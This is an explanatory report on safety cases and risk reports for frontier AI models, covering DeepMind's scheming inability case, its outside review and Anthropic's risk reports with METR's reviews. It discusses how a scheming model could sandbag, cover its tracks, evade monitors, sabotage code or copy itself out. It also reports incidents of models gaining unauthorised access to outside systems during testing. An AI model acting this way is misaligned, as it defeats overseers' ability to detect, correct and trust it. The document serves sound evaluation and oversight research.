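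Developers look for signs of sandbagging in what models write. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic used a model to check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities (Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). By the formula above, a clean sample of that size would show that fewer than 3 in 1,000 transcripts contained sandbagging that the checker could recognise, but it would not rule out sandbagging that left no trace in the text. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would sandbag without ever mentioning it in its written reasoning. Mowshowitz doubts that this will remain true, and a model capable enough to fool its testers might also be able to leave any mention of sandbagging out of its reasoning.

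Redwood Research argues that a clean result on any test of a model's behavior is reassuring only if the test would have caught a misaligned model. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that its model is seriously misaligned at 10%, and its tests never raise false alarms. If the tests catch 90% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If they catch only 10%, a clean result lowers it only to about 9%.

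Nobody knows how often testers would detect a new model hiding an ability. Researchers can train models to hide an ability and see whether testers find it. AISI has used a similar exercise to compare ten ways of detecting this behavior, known as sandbagging, but a method that works on a model trained to sandbag might fail on one that learned to by itself.

### Does the test measure what it claims to?

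A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers say it measures. Anthropic's November post gives the example of conversations about suicide. A model that refuses to discuss the subject will score perfectly on a test that counts refusals, but it will fail to direct a person in crisis to human help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it accepts harmful ones.

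Cheating can also spoil a test. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. A model that passes by finding the answer in the test system has not shown the skill the tester wanted to measure, although it may have shown another worrying one.

Small choices in test design can also change scores, such as the order of the possible answers or the use of open questions instead of multiple-choice ones. Anthropic advises developers to have measurement specialists and subject experts design tests together, check AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty, and describe the set-up in enough detail for others to repeat it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper about benchmarks for language models, gives similar advice and adds that designers should define what they want to measure and justify the claim that their test measures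 it.

Steph Batalis, who writes about AI and biology, suggests asking what researchers actually measured and what claims the result supports (*What Did We Actually Measure?*, 2026). In the Mythos 5.2 trial, Anthropic measured the quality of reports on bacteriophages and rare-earth metals, and people's estimates of the time they had saved. This supports the claim that the model greatly speeds up some scientific work. To conclude that it cannot replace scarce weapons experts, Anthropic also has to argue that the tasks call for the same skills as weapons work and that a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 is low enough.

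## Safety cases written for AI systems so far

A safety case for an AI model has to explain why good test results mean the model is safe enough to use. Researchers started working out how to write one in 2024. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for one of its models, and an outside team later spent three months looking for faults in it.

### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four kinds.

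| Argument | Claim | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. | The tests missed an ability, or someone later builds better tools around the model. |
| Control | The model could not cause a catastrophe, given the restrictions and monitoring around it. | A user or the model finds a way past them. |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended. | A rare input sets off behaviour that no test revealed, or the model is waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave. |
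| Deference | AI advisers that are at least as reliable as human experts judge the model to be safe. | The advisers are wrong or untrustworthy. |

They expected developers to start with inability arguments and move down the table as models improved, because an inability argument fails once a model can do the task in question.

For an inability argument, a red team lists the ways that users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks, which are easier than the real plans and chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans. The developer trains the model on these tasks to draw out as much ability as possible, and shows that it still fails. The developer must also argue that the model will remain incapable while it is in use, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding dangerous strategies. Clymer and colleagues think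 this last claim could be difficult to justify, because outsiders may build better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

A complete case covers a whole system of models, other software and staff. The developer lists the outcomes it considers unacceptable and defends its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model's weights. It then argues that the parts of the system are unlikely to cause any of those outcomes, either individually or together. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of a limit on the probability of catastrophe while the system is in use. They rated sixteen safety arguments on how practical they were, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would work for very powerful models, and none got full marks on all three.

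### How regulators could use them

Buhl and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a regulator could begin by requiring developers to submit safety cases, without having the power to reject them. The regulator's staff would learn how to judge a safety case, and the government could add powers later if models turned out to be dangerous.

Buhl and colleagues compared safety cases with fixed rules. Rules go out of date, and a regulator that writes them has to work out what counts as safe practice, even though the developer usually knows more. Safety cases make the developer do that work. But they are long, technical and perhaps partly secret, so the public can't easily check whether the regulator is doing its job. A regulator that depends on companies to understand the technology may also become too sympathetic to them. Buhl and colleagues still thought safety cases were worthwhile for the highest-risk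 systems, because the technology changes quickly and the few companies involved can afford the cost.

Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case sets a maximum rate of harm, which developers' policies lack. The developer would have to show that the chance of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below 1 in 10 million a year. ONR uses the same figure as its lower level for accidents that could kill 100 or more people. Buhl and colleagues offered the sketch only as an illustration and did not claim that any developer could support such a number with evidence.

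### A template for cyberattacks

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at GovAI and AISI tried to fill in one branch of a safety case, an inability argument that a model is not capable enough to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.

The developer starts by choosing "risk models", each of which combines an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In one, the AI helps a technical person without security training to attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in cybersecurity. The developer picks the easiest attacks that could do serious harm, because an AI that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

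The developer next chooses proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. It then tests the model on these tasks, with or without people involved. The developer has to defend an assumption at each step: that it chose the right attacks, that the tasks represent them, and that the testers got the model's best performance.

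This method works for attacks that resemble past ones. Developers can't test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on them to watch for new attacks after release and revise the safety case if they find any.

Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit on the risk because they thought a number would suggest more rigour than the test results could support. Buhl co-wrote both papers, so the difference probably reflects how much harder it is to complete a safety case than to sketch one. Goemans and colleagues called their template a proof of concept, and a full safety case, covering every risk over a model's whole life, did not seem feasible to them at the time. UK AISI was similarly cautious in *Safety cases at AISI* (2024) about full safety cases for models significantly more advanced than those available then.

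A developer could no longer use this template for the most capable models. A safety case for GPT-6 Astra, which broke into AISI's Zero Energy network, would need a control argument about its safeguards, its monitoring and who has access to it.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They studied scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. They considered three ways a scheming model could do damage inside the company: sabotaging code, sabotaging research, and steering people towards bad decisions.

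The safety case's main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. This avoids the harder problem of proving that the model has good aims. The argument has two branches, each with two claims.

| Branch | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What a misaligned model would need | At least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about itself and its setting and can use them | Papers by other researchers, which DeepMind described as expert consensus |
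| | The stealth of the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else | A short argument from how companies oversee their employees |
| What Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks | That level of stealth | Five tests |
| | Enough situational awareness | Eleven tests |

If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one can't cause it. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both, so its conclusion could still hold if one set of tests turned out to be wrong.

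One of the stealth tests measured whether the model could do something forbidden and then alter or delete the traces, and another whether it could phrase forbidden content so that an automated monitor missed it. The others involved breaking rules during a long task, coping with patterns of oversight, and influencing people's decisions. In most of the situational awareness tests, the model had to realise that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file.

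### The outside review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, April 2026) reviews this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had experience in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, although some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind explained what it meant by the main claim before they started, and had a chance to comment on a draft.

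The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and examining safety cases. It sets a high standard, under which no credible doubt that could change the conclusion should remain. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped create the method, so the review also demonstrated his own work.

Each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts before discussing it with the others, so that they would not all focus on the same problems. They then checked what the main claim covered, drew a model of the system, made their own list of ways it could cause harm, and went through the argument step by step. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, an approach they took from Nancy Leveson, who sees it as a way to counter confirmation bias.

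They praised DeepMind for stating its argument clearly, publishing its tests and admitting many of the weaknesses, but found that important parts of the case were missing.

DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In another paper it had said that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that DeepMind still had to say what its safety case covered, and they defined severe harm as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or injures thousands.

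The case also did not describe the system, so readers couldn't tell whether "the model" meant only the language model or also its memory, tools and safeguards. The reviewers drew their own diagram with eleven parts, including access controls, monitors, logs and the people who approve the model's work. They said DeepMind had tested only one of the eleven parts, the language model itself. This matters because the other parts can make up for abilities the model lacks. For example, a model that is poor at working out its situation may not need that ability if its instructions describe the company's network or its memory lets it collect details over many sessions.

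DeepMind also left it unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use by its own researchers or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. A coding assistant that can change Google's cloud services could do far more damage than one confined to a research group.

### Could a model cause severe harm without stealth?

According to DeepMind, ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a misaligned model would need to be just as skilled at hiding its actions. The reviewers looked for cases where people had caused great harm without such skill.

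On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Barrett and colleagues put the losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases someone had access to an important system, and ordinary checks failed.

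Some of these examples count less against DeepMind than others. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion limit. Both incidents were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument was about a model that causes harm on purpose. DeepMind could reply that a saboteur has something to hide, unlike people who make honest mistakes.

But its main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm, with no exception for accidents. The CrowdStrike outage also shows that one bad change can get through review and do billions of dollars of damage before anyone can stop it. A misaligned model that wanted to cause an outage would need to hide its intentions only until someone approved the change, which takes some stealth, but perhaps less than the most skilled humans have.

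The reviewers give the example of an engineer who lets a coding agent work on systems close to those customers use. The agent changes some settings and submits the change with a plausible summary. The change passes the automated checks, and a colleague approves it without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. When traffic rises, the new settings cause a chain of failures at businesses that depend on Google's cloud, such as hospitals and airlines. The agent needs to be able to write and modify code. Stealth and situational awareness would help it but are not necessary, so a model could pass DeepMind's tests and still cause this harm.

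Barrett and colleagues found that the papers DeepMind cited supported the claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. None of the papers showed that a "basic" level was the minimum needed for severe harm.

### How much the test results show

The reviewers asked whether each result would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. A model that lacks stealth should fail a test of covering its tracks, but a stealthy model might also fail if it is bad at using the test's tools. Failure is therefore only partial evidence that a model lacks stealth.

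They found that two of the five stealth tests, those on covering tracks and evading a monitor, meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. The test of rule-breaking in a long task was less informative, because a model could fail it through bad planning. The other two gave weak evidence against the claim. In one of them, current models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests used the same trick with a configuration file, and the reviewers thought the eleven amounted to about three different tests. All eleven measured what the model did, so they couldn't distinguish a model that did not understand its situation from one that understood it and chose not to act.

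The reviewers concluded that both sets of results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the more important claim that the model would lack the same abilities in real use. They gave these judgements in words because any numbers would have been highly subjective.

### Three counter-cases

Barrett and colleagues also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. A counter-case does not have to show that the system will cause harm.

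One counter-case concerns DeepMind's use of tests. Individual tests had problems, and DeepMind had no way to rule out sandbagging. The reviewers also argue that no set of behavioural tests could be enough for a system this dangerous. In industries where a failure could be catastrophic, engineers often aim for a failure probability of around 1 in a billion. By the rule for clean test results, showing this from testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure. Engineers therefore combine tests with other evidence, such as design analysis and records of past use, whereas DeepMind relied almost entirely on tests. AI developers have little of this evidence, so the objection applies as much to the rest of the field as to DeepMind.

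DeepMind assumed that people would oversee the model at least as closely as they oversee employees. But an AI model works faster than an employee and can produce more than anyone has time to read. Thousands of copies can make the same mistake at once. People also tend to trust a system that has worked well so far, and a company saves money by checking it less. If the model helps to write the software that monitors it, the monitoring is no longer independent. DeepMind raised several of these problems itself but did not resolve them.

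This counter-case also shows that DeepMind mixed two kinds of argument. The paper presents an inability argument, which should hold even without safeguards. But the model needs great stealth only if someone is watching it, so DeepMind was partly making a control argument. A control argument needs evidence that the oversight works, and DeepMind gave very little.

The remaining objection is that DeepMind described its product but not its organisation. A test result applies to one version of a model, and developers update their models often. A reader would need to know that the company controls those updates, protects its testing software from the model under test, employs competent safety staff and gives someone the authority to stop a release. Product tests alone are never enough in aviation, nuclear power or medicine. This gap is the easiest of the three to close, because DeepMind could describe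 its procedures without new scientific research.

### Did the case affect a release?

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make any decisions. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case and says that an experimental version of the model had not reached an alert threshold. But DeepMind's September 2025 safety framework described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory, and the paper might have been only research.

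The reviewers held the case to the standard for a decision to deploy a system that could do severe harm. By that standard, the missing definitions and the lack of any estimate of residual risk are serious failures, but most of these omissions would be reasonable in a research paper about new tests. The reviewers acknowledge that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind. DeepMind could have avoided the confusion by saying what the case was for.

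### Justifying a finished model

Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI researchers have borrowed the name and basic idea of a safety case but left out much of the practice. In other industries, engineers start the case early and use it to guide the design, whereas AI safety cases are mostly arguments that a finished model is safe to release. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, focused on deployment decisions and said only that developers could adapt their method to training decisions.

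Feakins and colleagues compare AI systems with aircraft. A plane is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash during tests. They want an AI safety case to cover decisions such as which data to train on, and whether a new design would make the model's written reasoning harder to follow. Their worked example covers weapons and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. Every hazard in it has separate arguments for development, deployment and the period after release.

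Feakins and colleagues also object that, in the cyber template, the claim about new kinds of attack has evidence but no argument explaining why that evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues found the same fault in DeepMind's case. Feakins and colleagues reject Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers should read a "risk case" alongside each safety case, citing the Ministry of Defence's rejection of risk cases. But risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, whereas Clymer and colleagues wanted reviewers to see both sides of the argument, as in a trial. Barrett and colleagues found real problems using counter-cases, a similar method.

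AI researchers can argue that testing the finished product will always be a larger part of a safety case for AI than for aircraft, because they have less control over what they build. Engineers can calculate how a thicker wing will behave, but developers who remove dangerous documents from the training data have to test the model to find out what it still knows.

Even so, Feakins and colleagues are right that developers should start the safety case earlier. When tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic's biology tests were, it would help to know what the company did to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. An early draft would also let reviewers object before the company had paid for the training run. It would contain little evidence, but the first version of a nuclear safety case is also mostly principles and intentions. OpenAI's new safety review before internal use is a step in this direction,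 although the model already exists by then.

### Does writing a safety case harm judgement?

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that developers should focus on risk reports because people who set out to show that a model is safe will reason worse about whether it is. He thinks this problem is worse at AI companies, because a company would very likely carry on even if it couldn't write a good safety case. The people writing the safety case would then be under pressure to make the company look as good as possible.

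Greenblatt would prefer a report that gathers the evidence about risk, including evidence that looks bad. It would describe incidents, security failures and broken commitments, include interviews with employees, and identify where there was too little evidence to rule something out. It would give the strongest arguments on both sides but would not have to conclude how large the risk was. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would check the report and comment on anything the company had removed before publication. Ideally, outsiders working inside the company would write it.

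He discusses a strong counterargument to his own view, about the burden of proof. Evidence about AI risk will probably be thin, and companies can avoid looking for signs of danger. If companies only have to report evidence, readers may conclude there is no compelling sign of danger and the company can go ahead. But readers may conclude that a company should stop if it has to argue that its system is safe and fails.

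Greenblatt agrees that developers should have to show that their models are safe. But he expects them to write bad safety cases, and he doubts that people would take strong action just because a case was weak. He suggests that a company could include a safety case in its risk report, where others would criticise it.

Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case already gathers evidence about risk throughout development. In their view, Greenblatt is describing what safety engineers call "paper safety", as in the safety case that failed to protect the crew of the Nimrod. This defends safety cases in principle, but Greenblatt is predicting what AI companies will do in practice.

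DeepMind's case gives a little evidence that writing a safety case does not stop researchers from looking for weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues' review lists 20 defeaters, or reasons the case's argument might fail. DeepMind's researchers had already noted ten of them, and the other ten came from people whose job was to find fault. But DeepMind's researchers did not resolve the weaknesses they had noted. They said the case would hold for the near future without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why those risks were acceptable.

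Greenblatt's worry is therefore strongest where nobody outside the company examines the argument. His own proposal also depends on outside reviewers, because a company can leave evidence out of a report as easily as it can write a one-sided argument. The two approaches differ mainly in how they treat unclear evidence. If a regulator can refuse a safety case, uncertainty counts against the developer. No AI developer faces such a refusal under its own policy, so for now safety cases lack much of the advantage they would otherwise have over risk reports. Anthropic's risk reports combine the two approaches by presenting evidence and arguing for a conclusion.

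### Cost and time

Four person-months is little work for a frontier developer, but it covered only one round of review of one type of harm from one model. A full safety case would also have to cover weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers, and show that nothing important was missing. It would probably need several rounds of review, with the developer answering objections and supplying documents.

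The timing of reviews is a bigger problem than their cost. DeepMind's case covered Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors for about four months. The review took three months and came out eleven months after the case. By then the case had long expired, and the review could not have influenced the model's release.

A review could be much faster. Working full time, the six reviewers could have finished the four person-months of work in about three weeks, assuming they could divide it up. They also spent much of their effort reconstructing information that DeepMind could have given them, such as a description of the system. Many of their main doubts were clear from the first reading. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact with DeepMind, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before going further. They suggest that future work look at involving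 reviewers earlier in development.

Practice safety cases for hypothetical models are a limited guide to writing one for a real model. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic says the company had written detailed cases for hypothetical future models before it wrote one about models in use. He says the focus of the work changed quite dramatically when the company had to describe its actual security and the evidence it could actually get.

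Companies other than AI developers also need safety cases. A later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The company has to show that its robots are safe, but it can't examine the AI model the way the model's developer can. A safety case for the model would help, because the company could include it in the safety case for its robots, as a carmaker might do with one for a supplier's brakes. The study found that frontier developers do not currently provide such cases. DeepMind's paper was the closest available.

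AI could also write safety cases, which would save time. The study warns that the result may read well even if nobody at the company understands the risks. In the past, a good safety case was a sign that its writers understood the system. The study proposes that whoever approves a system should have to explain the argument, predict how the system will behave, challenge the reasoning and say what they do not understand. It includes tests for this, but nobody had yet taken them.

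## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing in current practice to externally reviewed safety cases. METR, the research group that compared developers' policies in 2025, has reviewed at least part of each report discussed below. But the models were already in use when Anthropic published the reports, and METR had no power to reject them.

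### From a practice exercise to a regular report

Anthropic started with a pilot. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes it as practice for duties the company might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues examined whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might take misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. According to the pilot report itself (Anthropic, 2025), the company finished the main draft on 20 August and then edited it in response to reviews by METR and an internal team. It published the report and both reviews on 28 October.

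In February 2026 Anthropic published a 53-page *Sabotage Risk Report* on one new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again rated the risk as very low. It had promised such reports because it expected its models to approach its threshold for autonomous AI research, according to a statement quoted by the news site SOFX (2026). Its first report on all its models, *Risk Report* (2026), came out the same month and covered automated research as well as sabotage.

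Anthropic's second company-wide report, the August *Risk Report* (2026), is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The most capable models it covers are Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic published the report on 14 August and raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from very low to low.

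### When Anthropic must report, and when outsiders must review

Anthropic's policy calls for risk reports every three to six months rather than with each release, and for separate analyses in between for significantly more capable or riskier models. A risk report may describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic's August report described the company as of 15 July, the full 30 days before publication.

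Anthropic's experts draft the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and send it to the board. The report must explain whether the benefits of the models justify the risks. It must also consider whether decisions made since the previous report to use new models internally still seem reasonable. At least 200 employees receive an unredacted copy, so they can object if the public version leaves out something important.

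An external review is compulsory only if two conditions hold:

- The report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.
- The public version omits so much that an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions.

A model could therefore cross the thresholds for weapons or misalignment without triggering a mandatory review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request a review of the August report, so the policy did not require METR's reviews of it.

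When the policy requires a review, the trust must approve the reviewer, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no family member, partner or housemate who works there. Anthropic sends the reviewer the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It may withhold information only where necessary to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer assesses the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information.

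Anthropic eventually wants reviewers to finish before the board and the trust consider a report. Even then, a model could be released before the review is done, because the reports are scheduled separately from model releases.

### What Anthropic argued about misalignment in August

Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it can influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how the model should behave. Honest mistakes and careless code do not count.

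The report concentrates on eight ways a misaligned model could help to cause a catastrophe, which fall into four pairs:

- It could damage safety research, either by holding back effort in general or by sabotaging particular projects.
- It could help future misaligned models, by hiding weaknesses in computer code or tampering with training data.
- It could escape control, by copying itself to outside computers or running unnoticed on Anthropic's own.
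- It could interfere with research at other AI developers or with decisions in major governments.

Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is any kind it has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, which means that it appears in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, which means that it appears only in situations narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the risk is:

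probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The total for the eight pathways is the sum of the three results. Anthropic rates the parts of the formula in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Expected harm | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
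| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with the expected harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

Claims 7 and 8 cover what the table leaves out. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are sufficient for assessing the risk. Claim 8 is that there is a low risk from misalignment that someone has deliberately put into a model.

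Most of the argument depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", or abilities to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. The evidence comes from tests in which the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. If the models can't hide misbehaviour, Anthropic can treat the absence of visible misbehaviour as evidence that there is little of it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

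Some invented figures show why. Suppose there is a 1% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment, a 10% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail. The risk is:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

Now suppose that the model is better at hiding than Anthropic thought. Its good behaviour in tests is less reassuring, so the first figure might rise to 5%. It would also be more likely to evade monitoring, so the last might rise to 90%:

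0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0045, or about 1 in 220

The risk is nine times as high because one mistaken claim changed two parts of the formula.

### The evidence for the other claims

For known misalignment (Claim 2), Anthropic argues that the bad behaviour it has seen came from models trying too hard to finish a task, and that none of it was covert or catastrophic. It makes an exception for sandbagging, which is hard to detect. Anthropic had also not yet examined the records of an incident involving Mythos 5 during testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

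Anthropic gives four reasons to think that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely (Claim 3). Earlier models trained in similar ways had not shown it. Models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned behaved badly in obvious ways. Anthropic found no likely source of misalignment in the new models' training, and no sign of it in tests of their behaviour. Anthropic became less confident in the evidence from deliberately misaligned models after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

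The evidence on context-dependent misalignment (Claim 4) is similar but weaker, because a rare problem is easier to miss. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right in a row to cause a catastrophe, and that its current models are not capable enough to do so.

Claim 5, about safeguards, has four steps: a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, Anthropic would detect at least one, and it would then stop the harm. Automated monitors check much of the models' internal work and staff review the most worrying cases, though Anthropic acknowledges gaps.

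Monitoring is more likely to catch a model that makes many attempts. If it catches 10% of them and they are independent, the chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The attempts would not be independent if the model had learned where the monitoring was weak. If a single attempt is enough to do permanent damage, the chance of catching it is only 10%. Anthropic therefore makes a separate argument about irreversible harm, such as a model copying itself to outside computers.

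Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards against unknown pervasive misalignment (Claim 6), which it calls only "somewhat likely" to work. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz rejects even this, because nobody has acted on misalignment that they haven't detected. The criticism is fair, but monitoring could still catch a harmful action even if nobody understood its cause.

Mowshowitz also doubts that the eight pathways are enough (Claim 7), since a developer can rule out every danger on its own list and still miss others. On Claim 8, Anthropic argues that it is hard to plant a hidden flaw in a model undetected and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz replies that someone could plant a flaw for a smaller purpose and cause much more harm than they intended.

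His objection to leaving out accidents resembles one that Barrett and colleagues made to Google DeepMind's safety case. Anthropic defines misalignment to exclude accidents, so it avoids DeepMind's mistake of claiming more than it had argued. But assessing the total risk from using Mythos 5 inside Anthropic still requires an argument about careless behaviour.

### Stated limits and the "low" rating

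Anthropic lists four main limits to its argument:

- The models might be better at covert action than it believes.
- Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.
- They might recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

Anthropic also asked Claude to review the chapter and published the review. Claude pointed out that Anthropic had repeatedly trained models on records of other models pretending to be aligned, which could make its behavioural tests less reliable. The criticism was useful, but a model's review of its own developer's risk assessment is not independent.

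Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" after the recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz would have leaned towards "medium", and noted that nobody has strictly defined these terms. Without definitions, they cannot tell whether they disagree about the risk or only about the label.

The August report also describes a review Anthropic held before using Model 2 internally. The company first used the model on a small scale, in places with better controls. The review was much shorter than a full risk assessment and consisted mainly of discussions among senior people. Most of the evidence came from earlier checkpoints because the finished model was new. This review is the closest in timing to a safety case review of all those Anthropic describes, but it was internal.

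### METR's first three reviews

Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its pilot risk report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This let METR comment on whether the redactions were justified.

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report followed in March, and Anthropic again provided an unredacted version. For the full review, METR (2026) also used the system card, outside research and its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete. In the summary, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

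METR's main disagreement was about Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. It recommended that Anthropic study evaluation awareness in more depth, and also study whether models disguise misaligned reasoning. Anthropic revised its report, and METR wrote a second review (2026) of the version it received on 3 March.

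METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before release would not have had this evidence. The evidence was also weaker than it seemed, because Anthropic did not discover until August that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems in January, during a test that was supposed to be offline.

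In May METR reviewed the chapter on automated research in the February company-wide report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic's planned changes to the report led METR to update its review, and METR (2026) published both versions together. In the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR was criticizing the argument, which does not mean it thought the risk was high.

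### METR's review of October 2026

On 20 October, METR published its review of the August misalignment chapter, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and considered their review relatively lightweight. They could test whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, but had little way to check the evidence itself.

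METR's reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk in July had been low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

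Anthropic argued that its models lacked certain abilities, that they were probably not seriously misaligned, and that its safeguards would probably catch them if they were. Clymer and colleagues call these inability, trustworthiness and control arguments. METR's agreement depends mainly on the inability argument, which becomes less convincing as models become more capable.

Anthropic already had more capable models when the review came out. Summarizing METR's later work, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5. These estimates are informal, and they measure productivity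 rather than the ability to cause a catastrophe. Still, a reader in October could not safely assume that METR's agreement about July's models applied to the models Anthropic was using by then.

METR's doubts about the report's methods also weaken Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, because those methods might have led to the same conclusion even if the risk had been higher. METR could still think the risk was low because it had its own reasons to believe the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

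A regulator that used safety cases might have rejected the August argument even if it shared METR's best guess, because a safety case must adequately support its conclusion, even one that is probably correct. Anthropic would then have had to stop using models whose risk was probably low. Requiring that is easier to justify when the danger could be irreversible, especially if the company can fix the argument in a few weeks.

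Examples that Anthropic had redacted from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So someone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

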